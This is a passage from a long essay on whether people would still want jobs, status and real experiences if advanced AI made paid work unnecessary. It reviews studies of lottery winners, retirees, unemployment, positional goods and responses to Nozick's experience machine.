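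Most workers say they would leave on full pay, but most winners who could afford to leave don't, which is harder to explain. The winners may be unusual, or workers may be bad at predicting how they would feel after six months at home. The two groups also faced different choices. Jacobs asked people whether they would leave or stay, whereas a winner can often go down to three days a week. Many of his respondents might have kept their jobs if they could have done the same. If so, people may want fewer hours and less compulsion to work, and a society that no longer needed their labour could offer both without abolishing jobs.

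Lottery winners also have a social reason to keep working, since someone who quits at forty will find her friends busy on weekdays. Chan and colleagues report that couples who retire together generally do well, while couples who retire at different times can run into friction. If everyone had weekdays free, quitting might be much more attractive than it is to a lottery winner today. The high share of winners who keep working could therefore overstate how many people would work if nobody needed to.

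### Chosen and forced retirement

Retirees are the most familiar example of people who live without paid work, and in large American surveys that follow people over time, more than 90% of them are satisfied with their lives. Mo Wang, whose study Chan and colleagues describe, found that wellbeing barely changed for about 70% of people as they retired. About 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5%, many of whom had left stressful or unhappy situations, steadily improved. He found no group whose wellbeing fell and stayed low, but his data covered only people who survived for about eight years after retiring, so he may have missed some of the worst cases.

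However, 20% to 30% of retirees feel that they were forced out, for example by illness or job loss. Studies in several countries have found that they are in worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after the researchers adjusted for income, previous health and kind of job. Such adjustments are never perfect, because someone who had to stop work with a bad back has other reasons to be unhappy, and a questionnaire won't capture all of them.

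A study of mothers also supports this conclusion. Their wellbeing depended most on whether their situation matched what they wanted. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were doing worst, even compared with those who worked because they needed the money and would rather have been at home. If work were something everyone needed, or only a burden, having a job should have affected mothers in the same way whatever they preferred.

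This matters because automation could put people out of work against their will. A fifty-year-old translator whose clients all switch to AI may feel like a forced retiree, even with a generous income. The evidence on retirement is a poor guide to her grandchildren, who would have no career to lose. They also couldn't see their free time as many retirees do, as something earned through forty years of work.

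Retirement does some harm that contented retirees might not notice. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis used differences in countries' retirement policies to estimate the effect of retiring early, and found that it significantly reduced people's mental abilities. Later studies found the same in the United States and Britain. Retirees also report slightly less purpose in life on average, although people leaving physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often report more. Someone who fully understood the risk to her memory might want to keep doing something difficult, though not necessarily a job.

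### What a job provides besides pay

Unemployed people do much worse than retirees. A Danish study of factory closures found that workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die that year, and still 11% more likely twenty years later. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so lost pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Other studies also find that unemployment harms people more than the lost income would predict.

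The social psychologist Marie Jahoda thought that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose five benefits of work other than pay. In her influential account, pay is the manifest benefit of a job, and the other five are latent, meaning that the job provides them without anybody intending it. A job structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a collective purpose larger than their own aims, gives them status and an identity, and makes them do something regularly.

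David Fryer disagreed with Jahoda and argued that the main problem is the missing income. People who can't pay next month's rent can't plan for next year either, and in his view this loss of control over their lives causes the distress. Jahoda's account makes unemployed people sound as if they need somebody to organise their day, but Fryer thought they could do it themselves if they had the money.

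In a world of abundance, a secure income would solve most of the problem if Fryer is right. But if Jahoda is right, people with plenty of money would still lack most of what their jobs had given them, and would want jobs or something else that provided the same things.

Peter Creed and S. R. Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed people in Australia and found both partly right. Financial strain was the best predictor of how people felt, which supports Fryer's theory. Status, time structure and collective purpose also helped to predict it, but social contact and regular activity didn't. They studied people at only one point in time, so some of the causation may run the other way. Someone who is depressed may find it harder to structure the day and worry more about money.

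European studies have found that unemployed people don't necessarily see less of friends and family, and some see more of them. When they do withdraw from clubs and outings, lack of money explains much of it. But people often say they would miss their colleagues, and more time with family doesn't replace a colleague you liked. The 23% of workers in Jacobs's survey who mainly valued the social side of their job might well miss it.

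The best evidence about status comes from unemployed people who are looking for a job when they reach pension age and officially become retired. A German study found that their life satisfaction rose significantly at that point, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant increase in government payments or social activity.

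Neither theory can easily explain this without status. These people had no job before or afterwards. They weren't noticeably richer, so Fryer's account doesn't fit well, and their days were no more structured than before. The main change was that nobody, including themselves, expected them to have a job any more. The status involved is closer to the good opinion that Ruth might look for in a choir than to rank, since turning 65 doesn't put anyone ahead of their neighbours.

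Much of what people lose with a job may therefore depend on other people's expectations. In the earlier Blue Rose poll, 67% of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. That partly reflects how people feel about work, but such opinions also make unemployed people miserable. Across 29 studies that Chan and colleagues cite, the harm from unemployment varied with how strongly people in a country were expected to work. A British study found that unemployment hurt people less if their partner, the other adults in their household or many people in their region were also out of work, even though high local unemployment makes it harder to find another job.

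So if hardly anybody worked, not working might feel much less shameful. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* offers some historical support with the example of eighteenth-century aristocrats, who didn't work for pay or look to work for meaning. Those at court lived among others who felt the same. But their servants and tenants had to work, and being above such people was probably a large part of the appeal. A whole society can't live like that unless machines can fill the role of servants.

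The transition could be worse than either the old world or the new one. If AI took over office work but not construction for twenty years, most people would still respect those with jobs, and former office workers would be in the same position as unemployed people today. High unemployment also doesn't ease every harm of being out of work. In the Danish study, the effect on deaths was larger where local unemployment was high.

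### How people feel and how they judge their lives

Researchers get different answers about work depending on whether they ask people how they feel during the day or how satisfied they are with their lives. Andreas Knabe and colleagues compared employed and unemployed people on both measures. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives, but on average they felt about as good during the day. They felt bad about being unemployed, but they also spent more of the day on things people enjoy, and most people don't much enjoy working.

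In *The paradox of work*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) finds the same ambivalence in a collection of American life stories from the 1930s. He writes that people tend not to enjoy their work when you look closely at it, but they keep returning to it when they explain what made their lives meaningful. He admits that the tellers may have valued work more because it was scarce at the time.

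People who want a life without paid work may be thinking about how their days would feel, while people who reject it may be thinking about how they would judge their lives as a whole. Neither group is obviously mistaken. An hour in a cold warehouse is unpleasant whatever a person's values, but people judge their lives by standards they have partly learned from others, so these judgements seem more likely than the feelings to change with the culture.

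Some of the standards might survive, such as the idea that a good life should involve doing something useful or difficult. Existing alternatives to paid work can partly satisfy these. Volunteering improves older people's life satisfaction and sense of purpose, and in some studies an hour or two a week is enough. Volunteers benefit more if they do a variety of things and feel appreciated. Hobbies also help, particularly active ones. Looking after grandchildren now and then is generally good for mental health, but being their main carer often isn't.

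If one afternoon a week at a food bank can do so much, most people probably don't need forty hours of work to have a purpose. This fits the lottery winners who cut their hours and the workers who told Jacobs they would volunteer. It suggests that most people want several things that jobs happen to supply together, and would be willing to get them separately. It is harder to explain why a fifth refused 120% of their salary. Some of them must love the work itself. Others may not have trusted the guarantee or been able to imagine what they would do all day.

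### Work as bargaining power

Jahoda's list leaves out bargaining power, which people may care about a great deal. Employers and governments need workers, so workers can make demands by threatening to stop working. An opinion piece, Jacobin's *Work, Well-Being, and the Prospect of Job Extinction* (2025), warns that if AI eliminates work, it will also eliminate the power workers would need to resist. Teslo suspects that something similar explains the Blue Rose results. She thinks people sense that they would lose the leverage their labour now gives them, even if they have no name for it.

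The groups in Chan and colleagues' review offer some support for this worry. Women who earn their own money find it easier to leave unhappy marriages. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because more of the women had given up years of earning to raise children. A spouse who relies on someone else's income can live comfortably for decades and not discover how little power she has until the marriage ends.

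In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. The jobs were secure and well paid, and the workload was often light. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than people in private firms, and many young people in the Gulf would rather wait unemployed for a government job than take a private one. We can't infer from this that they want to work, because the job was how they got their share of the oil money. We would know much more if the state had paid the same salary to people who stayed at home.

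The arrangement also left citizens dependent on the state. Citizens have little to bargain with when the state doesn't need their labour or taxes. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, governments cut subsidies on necessities and often responded with more repression when people objected.

But if people want jobs mainly for bargaining power, a guaranteed job would give them little of it in a world with advanced AI. A strike works because the employer loses something. Nobody would lose much if people stopped doing jobs that existed only to keep them occupied, so workers in those jobs would depend on the government as much as people on a guaranteed income do. They would need some other source of power, such as votes that count or property that the government can't easily take away. Ramamurti reports that the largest group in the 2025 Blue Rose poll thought every citizen should own an equal share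 of robots and AI systems. Owners with legal rights would probably be in a stronger position than people with pointless jobs, although they would still depend on the courts to enforce those rights.

People would therefore still want bargaining power after paid work ended, but wanting a job as a way to get it would make less and less sense. No pollster seems to have asked whether people would still want jobs if they had a secure share of the wealth and a real say in how society was run.

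### If machines did everything better

The lottery winners who went back to work were still useful there, as are retirees who volunteer and parents who stay at home. None of the people in these studies has lived alongside machines that could do everything they did, only better, and much of their contentment may depend on the absence of such machines.

*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which a machine that can do a task makes that task less meaningful, even for people who keep their jobs and still do it by hand. People accept lower pay for work they find meaningful, so employers have to pay them more when that meaning is lost. The company that sells the machine can then charge more for it. As a result, an invention can be profitable even when it makes people worse off overall. The model identifies a loss that neither a guaranteed income nor a guaranteed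 job would repair, but we can't use it to work out how much meaning people would really lose.

How much people would lose without paid work may depend on whose opinion they care about. *Eudaimonic Jobs* (Naidu, 2023) proposes that decent work is work that the worker thinks is valued by people she values. High pay is one sign of that, but people do plenty of valued work without it. Knitting a jumper for a grandson fits this definition because he is pleased that his grandmother made it, even though factories make better ones. A radiologist's work would not fit if all her patients preferred to have a machine read their scans, however much she enjoyed reading them.

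Volunteering may be closer to the radiologist's case than the grandmother's. People who volunteer at a food bank now get satisfaction from knowing that families would go without if nobody turned up. If robots ran the food bank well and the staff let people help only to be kind, a volunteer might feel like a four-year-old who is allowed to stir the cake mix, but might not enjoy it as much, because the four-year-old believes she is helping.

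## Would people still compete for status?

Chess players have been losing to computers since the 1990s, and they still care a lot about their ratings against other people. Being worse than a machine evidently doesn't stop people from wanting to be better than one another. That desire could easily outlast paid work, and it would be hard to satisfy even in a rich society, because one person can rise in a ranking only if someone else falls.

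In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the essay in which he forecast a fifteen-hour week, Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as hunger, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them feel superior to others. He thought that a rich enough society could satisfy the absolute needs, and that people would then turn their energies to other things. But he conceded that the relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living.

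Keynes expected living standards in the leading countries to rise between four- and eightfold in a hundred years. He thought people were so used to striving that they would still need some work to be content, so he proposed sharing out what work remained. Three hours a day would be enough for most of them. Some people would still blindly pursue wealth, but the rest would no longer have to applaud them, because accumulating capital would be less useful to society. People would come to consider the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". His forecast therefore depended on a change in what people admire as well as on abundance.

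The abundance has largely arrived, with average real income in Britain and the United States now roughly four to six times what it was in 1930. Someone content with the average income of 1930 could in principle earn it in about six to ten hours a week, but full-time employees in most rich countries still work 35 to 40 or more. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes much of this to the well-off taking most of the gains in productivity since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. That may explain why a cashier still works full time, but not why a well-paid lawyer does. We can't tell from working hours alone whether she loves her job, wants things that nobody could buy in 1930, such as a flight to Japan, or is trying to keep up with other lawyers.

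### Positional goods and spending races

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional goods", the economist Fred Hirsch argued that rivalry persists as economies grow. Growth can give everyone a washing machine, but not a senior job or a cottage overlooking an empty valley. Hirsch noticed that such goods can be scarce for different reasons. The cottage gets worse as other people build cottages that spoil the view. A limited-edition handbag doesn't physically get worse when more people have one, but some owners like it less. Technology might replace the view, for instance with a very good virtual valley, but it can't keep the handbag rare if everyone has one.

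Robert Frank, another economist, explains how positional goods can draw people into a race that few of them want. Parents would like their children to go to a good school, which in practice means one that is better than most. Houses near such schools cost more, so a couple may work longer hours to afford one. That pushes up the price for the next couple, who then have to work longer too. Once everyone has done this, houses cost more and parents are more tired, but half of the children still go to schools in the bottom half. This can happen even if no parent is envious or vain. Frank compares the parents' spending to pollution because each buyer harms the others, and he proposes taxing it for the same reason.

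Spending by the rich can also affect people who never compete with them directly. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse found that Americans who aren't rich spend more and save less when they are exposed to rich households.

Advanced AI could end some of these competitions by removing the reward for winning. If every child had an excellent AI tutor and no career depended on exam results, a house near the best school would lose much of its appeal. But people would still want to live on the one street that overlooks the river, as Ruth did.

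### How comparison changes the value of abundance

A simple model shows how much difference comparisons could make. Suppose that a person's utility is

ln c − 0.5 ln C,

where c is her own consumption and C is the average consumption in her society. This is the same as 0.5 ln c + 0.5 ln(c/C), so half of the weight is on what she has and half is on how it compares with what others have.

If only her consumption rises tenfold, the average hardly moves, and she gains ln 10, or 2.30. If everyone's does, the average also rises tenfold, and she gains ln 10 − 0.5 ln 10, or 1.15. She still benefits from general growth, but only half as much as she might expect from imagining herself rich in today's world.

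Now suppose extra consumption stops being useful in itself, because everyone already has all the food, medicine and gadgets they could want. The first half of the formula levels off, leaving only 0.5 ln(c/C). A tenfold rise in everyone's consumption then benefits no one, but a tenfold rise for one person alone is still worth 1.15 to her. People in this position would have good reason to try to consume more than others, but wouldn't need to care whether the economy grew.

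They might also work a lot for no benefit. Suppose they can still earn a wage, w, and value free time as Ada did, so that each person's utility is

0.5 ln(c/C) + 1.5 ln(100 − h), with c = wh.

No one person can noticeably affect C, so the best h is where 0.5/h = 1.5/(100 − h), which gives 25 hours a week. If everybody cut their hours to five, nobody's relative position would change, and each would gain 1.5 ln(95/75), or 0.35, from the extra free time. But anyone who then went back to 25 hours would consume five times the average, gaining 0.5 ln 5, or 0.80, and losing only the 0.35, so an agreement to work less would be hard to keep without a law. Ben, who likes working, also chose 25 hours once he no longer needed the money. An economist who saw only the hours people worked couldn't tell Ben from the status-seekers, but the status-seekers would welcome a law limiting everyone to five hours,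 and Ben would hate it.

If machines did all the paid work, people could instead spend those hours on whatever earned them status, such as practising the violin or collecting followers. The model would work in much the same way.

The weight of 0.5 is an assumption, but it isn't absurd. In 2005 Francisco Alpizar and colleagues estimated from people's hypothetical choices that about 45% of the value of extra income came from the rise in their income relative to other people's.

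### Choosing between two worlds

In the 1990s Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health whether they would give up income for a higher rank. In a typical question of this kind, a person chooses between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both cases, so the second income buys twice as much. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% of respondents preferred to earn less and be ahead of others.

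How much people cared about relative position depended heavily on the good. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, collects results from several of these surveys. People cared most about their position in physical attractiveness and intelligence, and least about their position in holiday time. In a later survey, Solnick and Hemenway found that health and safety were also among the goods where relative position mattered least. They found that people cared more about their rank in good things, such as restaurant meals, than in bad ones, such as unpleasant dental work.

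The result about holidays fits Frank's account. If people compare incomes but not free time, they will tend to give up free time to raise their incomes. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, asked university students to choose between more income and shorter hours. 36% chose more income when the choice didn't affect how their incomes compared with other people's, and 47% chose it when it did.

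Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, choose €4,000 while others had €6,000, or state no preference. Only 32.8% chose to be ahead, even though it would have meant giving up just a quarter of their income, compared with half in the Harvard survey. The share was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the higher rank for everything except debt, which suggests that the questions do measure something about how people compare themselves with others.

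People may care more about rank as they grow richer, perhaps because they can already pay for necessities. In the German survey, people who were satisfied with their incomes were somewhat more likely to choose the world where they were ahead, although the link was statistically significant only after Behringer and colleagues controlled for several other attitudes. In a similar questionnaire, 33% of respondents chose being ahead of others with $50,000 over having $100,000, and 48% chose being ahead with $200,000 over having $400,000.

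These choices are all hypothetical, and some economists distrust them. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the survey is built and how much respondents know, and that people pursue real income in their actual choices. Migration is an example. A teacher from Manila who becomes a carer in London usually accepts a lower rank among the people around her in exchange for more money, and millions of people have made similar moves. But she may still compare herself with her cousins in Manila, and by that comparison her rank has risen.

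### The dispute about income and happiness

If people care mainly about relative income, economic growth should do little to make them happier. In 1974 Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that Americans as a whole hadn't become happier as the country grew richer. Both findings would make sense if people judge their income by comparing it with other people's. In the model, the weight on average consumption would then be 1 instead of 0.5, so a general rise in consumption would leave happiness unchanged.

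*Income and Happiness in the United States* supports a less extreme version. It compares people's incomes with those of others the same age, and finds that both absolute and relative income affect happiness, but relative income matters more.

The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, defends the opposite view, which she developed with Justin Wolfers. She finds that each doubling of income raises life satisfaction by about the same amount, with no clear point at which the gains stop. Across countries, the correlation between life satisfaction and the logarithm of income per head is roughly 80%. The relationship is about as strong between countries as within them.

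That last finding is the most damaging to Easterlin. Neighbours in the same society share the same average income, so the model implies that the richer one gets the full benefit of her extra income. Between countries, average income differs too, so the benefit should be only half as large. If the benefit is equally large in both cases, the weight on comparison must be close to zero.

Stevenson accepts that the United States is an awkward case, because happiness there stagnated in the late twentieth century while incomes rose. Since the early 1990s, the share of people who say they are "not too happy" has grown. She suggests that too much of the new income went to people who were already rich and got little happiness from it. Americans have also become lonelier, and their average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020. These explanations are plausible, but a supporter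 of Easterlin could argue that rising inequality made comparisons more painful.

On the whole, the evidence makes it hard to believe that only rank matters, at least at present incomes. But we can't tell from it what would happen after full automation, because even in the richest countries, more money still buys better housing and medical care. Stevenson says that her results don't rule out a point of satiation, where the benefits of consumption level off. If there is one, even a fairly weak concern for rank could become most of what people who reached it still wanted from money.

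### Why competition might persist

The desire for rank probably evolved, so it might persist even if rank no longer brought any benefits. High-ranking ancestors presumably left more surviving children, and people came to want rank without having to think about children. Similarly, a taste for sugar helped people who were short of calories, and people still have it where food is plentiful.

The supply of rank also can't grow, however rich people are and however well their machines work.

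The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), argues that abundance would shift demand towards things that stay scarce. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, and now less than 2% are. Once food was cheap, people spent more of their money on other things. Imas expects the same to happen with whatever AI can make. People would spend a growing share of their incomes on exclusive goods and on services they value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. He gives the example of Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each café.

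Some of his evidence about exclusivity comes from experiments in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023). When people were told that some of them would be barred at random from buying a specially designed T-shirt, those who could still buy it offered nearly 50% more. (Imas's essay says offers roughly doubled, which is more than the published paper reports.) In another experiment, participants bid anonymously for an art print. They offered more as the number of people who might be shut out went up, but not if they knew that those people wanted the print less than they did. Since nobody could see who had bought the print, they weren't showing off. They seem to have enjoyed having something that other people wanted and couldn't get.

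Imas describes later work in which he and Graelin Mandel sold art prints with different accounts of how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made work but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one, apparently because people felt that a machine could always make another.

Imas and Madarász also show that a company whose customers feel this way can make more money by turning some of them away at random. Luxury brands already burn unsold stock to protect their exclusivity. Even if machines could make enough of nearly everything, sellers would therefore have a motive to create shortages, which would encourage the desire for rank.

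But this argument combines the desire for human services with the desire for status. A patient who asks for a human nurse may want kindness from somebody who has been ill, and gains nothing if the patient in the next bed has to make do with a robot. So demand for human services could grow a great deal without any increase in competition for status. People may also spend their money on new inventions instead. Rich medieval households paid for live musicians, while people today are far richer but spend almost nothing on live performers, because they have recordings and films. Performers may not be typical, though, since spending on care and education hasn't shrunk in this way. We also can't infer from a taste for exclusive T-shirts how much people would sacrifice for rank when the stakes are larger.

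### Why it might weaken or change

People also want status for what it brings them, and some of those benefits would be available without it. High rank has long protected people in hard times, but a secure income would protect everyone. Other benefits would remain scarce. If two people want to marry the same man, only one can, and status may help. Influence could become more valuable, because whoever decides how to run powerful AI systems would affect everybody else. People might therefore care less about being richer than their neighbors and compete harder for positions overseeing AI.

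Culture also affects how strongly people desire status. *Conspicuous Consumption in the United States and China* estimates that Chinese consumers care 20% more than American ones about what their peers think of their spending. The anthropologist Richard Lee described how !Kung people in the Kalahari made fun of the meat a successful hunter brought home, so that he wouldn't think himself better than the others. This suggests that a society can limit rivalry, but also that the desire for status is strong enough that limiting it takes regular mockery.

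People might also compete for more kinds of status. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns responds to Imas by discussing "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people constantly rate one another and are placed in a single ranking by score. She points out that a world in which human presence is the scarce good needn't have just one ranking. Some people could admire gardeners, others fiddle players or amateur historians, and each group could pay little attention to the rest.

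More people can rank highly in something if they compete in many different fields. In a single field, 10% of people can be in the top tenth. If everyone competed in twenty fields, and their positions in each were unrelated, the chance of being in the top tenth of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The real figure would be lower because the same people tend to do well at several things. People also admire success in some fields more than in others. The best marrow-grower in the county knows that many of her neighbours would be more impressed by a film star, and she can easily find people online who grow bigger marrows. Still, paid jobs are now such an important source of status that their disappearance could leave room for many other sources.

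Finally, people might be able to remove the desire for status. Someone who no longer cared about rank could work less in a competitive society without minding that she fell behind, so she wouldn't need her neighbours to agree to work less too. This leaves open whether she would want to change herself in this way if she were fully informed. But those who kept their ambition would probably end up with most of the power, and they might not use it in the interests of those who no longer cared about rank.

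The same technology could also start new competitions for status. Attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in Solnick and Hemenway's survey, and nobody can buy much of either at present. In Germany, a child's IQ was the only item for which more people preferred to be ahead than to have more in absolute terms. If parents could pay to make their children more intelligent, presumably many would, and others would follow so that their children didn't come last. Greater intelligence would have benefits of its own, unlike the higher house prices in Frank's example.

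### Respect and rank

"Status" can mean respect or rank. Every member of Ruth's choir could be respected at once, but they couldn't all rank high. A rich society could satisfy nearly everyone if people mostly want respect, but if they want high rank, one person's gain would be another's loss, as in the last version of the model.

Economists have long had both motives in mind. Erzo Luttmer quotes Adam Smith's remark that nothing is so mortifying as having to expose our distress to the public, and that we pursue riches mainly out of concern for other people's feelings about us. A person with this motive would presumably be content if nobody looked down on them. Luttmer also quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that "men do not desire to be rich, but richer than other men", a desire that can be satisfied only if others are poorer.

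There is some evidence that people want respect and some that they want to be ahead of others. The unemployed Germans who became more satisfied when they officially retired hadn't overtaken anyone, so they had probably gained respect. The anonymous bidders for the art print had no audience to respect them, so they probably wanted to be ahead.

Solnick and Hemenway asked people to choose between earning twice as much as others and having a higher income that was half what others earned. Someone who chose the lower income may have wanted to look down on her neighbours, or may only have been afraid that they would look down on her. Imas and Madarász cite a similarly ambiguous finding, that the strongest opposition to raising the minimum wage comes from people who earn just above it. These people may enjoy having someone below them or dread being at the bottom.

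Behringer and colleagues could have added a third option, a world in which everybody had €3,000 a month, and asked people to compare it with the one in which they had €3,000 and others had €2,000. People who wanted rank would have a reason to prefer the unequal world, unlike people who wanted only respect. If someone did prefer it, the researchers could lower that person's income there to €2,900, then €2,800, to see how much they would pay for others to have less. Some people would choose equality because they care about others, so the test would underestimate how much they want rank, but it would still be much more informative than the usual question.

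Honours with a fixed standard and no limit on numbers offer a way to test, without surveys, whether people want rank. A karate club, for example, can give a black belt to everyone who is good enough. If better teaching doubled the number who passed, without making the exam easier, members who wanted rank should start asking for a second grade of black belt, while those who wanted the club's respect, or just to be good at karate, should value their belts as much as before.

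## Would people choose a life of pleasure?

Pleasure is easier to share out than rank, because one person can have more of it without anyone else having less. With advanced AI, people might eventually get as much pleasure as they liked from drugs, implants or simulated worlds. If they want status, money and holidays mainly for the feelings these bring, they could get those feelings directly instead. Hedonists about wellbeing would see nothing wrong with that, because they think only pleasure and pain ultimately make a person's life go well or badly for her.

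### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). Nozick supposed that scientists could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain. You would float in a tank, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you wouldn't remember that you had chosen this. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay outside for their sake. In the original version, you would come out briefly every two years to choose your next experiences, but in a 1989 version you would stay in for the rest of your life.

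Nozick expected most people to refuse. Because they would plug in if only their experiences mattered to them, he concluded that something else matters too. He thought we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and in his view there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. He thought many people also want contact with something deeper than a world that human beings have made up.

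He later gave an example that doesn't involve a machine. Few of us would wish for our children a happy life in which critics only pretended to admire their work and their partners had secret affairs, even if they never found out. People enjoy being loved because they think they are loved, and they want it to be true. An implant that made Ruth feel respected would fail her for the same reason.

So far the argument is about what people want, but hedonism is about what is good for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, we can't deduce one from the other. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't is making a mistake. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because contact with it is good for them. But this inference depends on there being no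 better explanation. If people refuse the machine because they dislike change or expect it to break down, their refusal is little evidence about the value of reality.

A philosopher who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants doesn't need this inference. On her view, people who want contact with reality lose something by entering the tank. But her view also implies that anyone who doesn't want it would be better off in the tank, which many people find hard to accept. Nozick rejected her view because he thought contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it for that reason.

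We can predict what people would choose without deciding whether they would be right, but we need to know why they refuse a life of pleasure, because some of their reasons might disappear.

### Asking people who are already inside

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine mostly because they want to keep the life they have. To test this, he reversed the example. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine that a man comes to the door and tells them that they have, by mistake, spent their whole life in an experience machine. They could stay connected or go back to reality.

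When De Brigard told students nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to return to it. Only 13% did when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% did when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He told one group that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% of them preferred to stay in the machine. He concluded that people value their status quo, even if it is virtual.

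Psychologists have found the same tendency in more ordinary decisions. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes a study of electricity customers, some with a reliable, expensive supply and some with a cheaper, less reliable one. They could choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred what they already had, and only 6% preferred what the other group had.

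De Brigard's results are less clear than those of the electricity study. His groups had about 24 students each, so the difference between 54% and 50% is about one student. Reversing the example also makes the machine the status quo, so the bias remains but now favours the machine (Rowland, 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*).

The philosopher Basil Smith raised a different objection, that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know, and that it isn't irrational to want to keep them. The same problem affects a case that Weijers devised. In it, you visit reality for a weekend and discover that most of your friends and family are in machines themselves or don't exist. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realise that he isn't the man you know as Dad. Someone who then goes back to the machine may be doing so only because they miss their father.

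### Choosing for a stranger

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) then tried to write a version without these distortions. First-year marketing and philosophy students each read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read the original, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

One of Weijers's new versions dealt with distractions such as doubts about whether the machine would work. Another asked what a stranger called Boris should do, on the theory that people are less attached to a stranger's life than to their own. A third added that Boris had already unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself far more there, so neither option was his status quo. In that version, 54.5% thought Boris should choose the machine, compared with 16% who chose it for themselves in the original. According to Weijers's later summary, the first change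 raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points, and each of the others raised it by 12.

These figures allow a rough estimate of why people refuse. About a fifth of the original refusals disappeared along with distractions such as distrust of the machine. Nearly another three tenths disappeared when Weijers reduced people's attachment to an existing life. Just over half remained, even though he described life in the machine as vastly more enjoyable. Concern for reality is the most obvious explanation for these remaining refusals.

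The estimate is crude because different students read each version, and the share due to each change may depend on the order in which Weijers made them. Asking about a stranger instead may also do more than remove a bias. Guido Löhr notes in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it for good. They may be thinking more clearly about the stranger, or they may care less whether the stranger's marriage is real.

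Students' written reasons suggest that distrust played a larger part. Weijers judged that 34% of those who refused the original machine had ignored the rules of the example, for instance by worrying that it would malfunction. He thought another 10% had overreacted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes part of the 10% figure, because it includes people who called the machine unnatural, an objection close to one of Nozick's own. Löhr found similar lapses among 39% of the laypeople who chose reality and 46% of the philosophers, so philosophical training doesn't seem to help. But people don't always know why they recoil from something, and a student asked for a reason may write the first one that comes to mind.

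People are attached to their present lives partly because of the particular people in them. In the conference talk *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) reported asking 140 American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would simulate improved versions of their friends and family. 42% thought they should. He told another 101 that their friends and family had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach, and 68% thought they should accept. He took this to mean that people matter to us more than reality does.

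The result supports Nozick more than Weijers allows. The machine offered the experience of being with friends and family in both versions. If more people turn it down when the real friends are still outside, they presumably want the friends and not just the experience. (Some may also have found the machine less alarming once everyone they knew had accepted.)

### When both lives are equally happy

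People who choose the machine may still care about reality. In Weijers's versions, the machine is so much more enjoyable than real life that someone could value both reality and pleasure and still choose the machine. Rowland tested this by telling people that a man would be equally happy in the machine or in real life, and asking which he should choose. Of the 81 people who answered, 73 said real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

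According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this study is seriously flawed because people couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would say. Rowland had already replied that people who were indifferent should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference when asked to explain their choice. His answer seems adequate, although an indifferent person might pick reality to break the tie.

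A bigger limitation is that a preference between equally happy lives can be very weak. Most people would take an original painting over a perfect copy at the same price, but many wouldn't pay much extra for the original. Rowland's study is good evidence that most people value reality to some degree. Weijers's study is evidence that about half would give it up for a great deal of pleasure, at least when choosing for a stranger.

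### The machine and the pill

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. Some of the difference may be because pills are more familiar. But people would also give up less by taking the pill. It would make them feel better without changing what they perceive, so they would keep their real friends and enjoy their company more.

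People may refuse the pill because they want their feelings to suit the situation. They might not want to be cheerful at a funeral, for example. So we can't use the pill to measure how much people care about reality. The pill question may still be the better guide to what they will choose, because companies seem more likely to sell better moods than lives in a tank.

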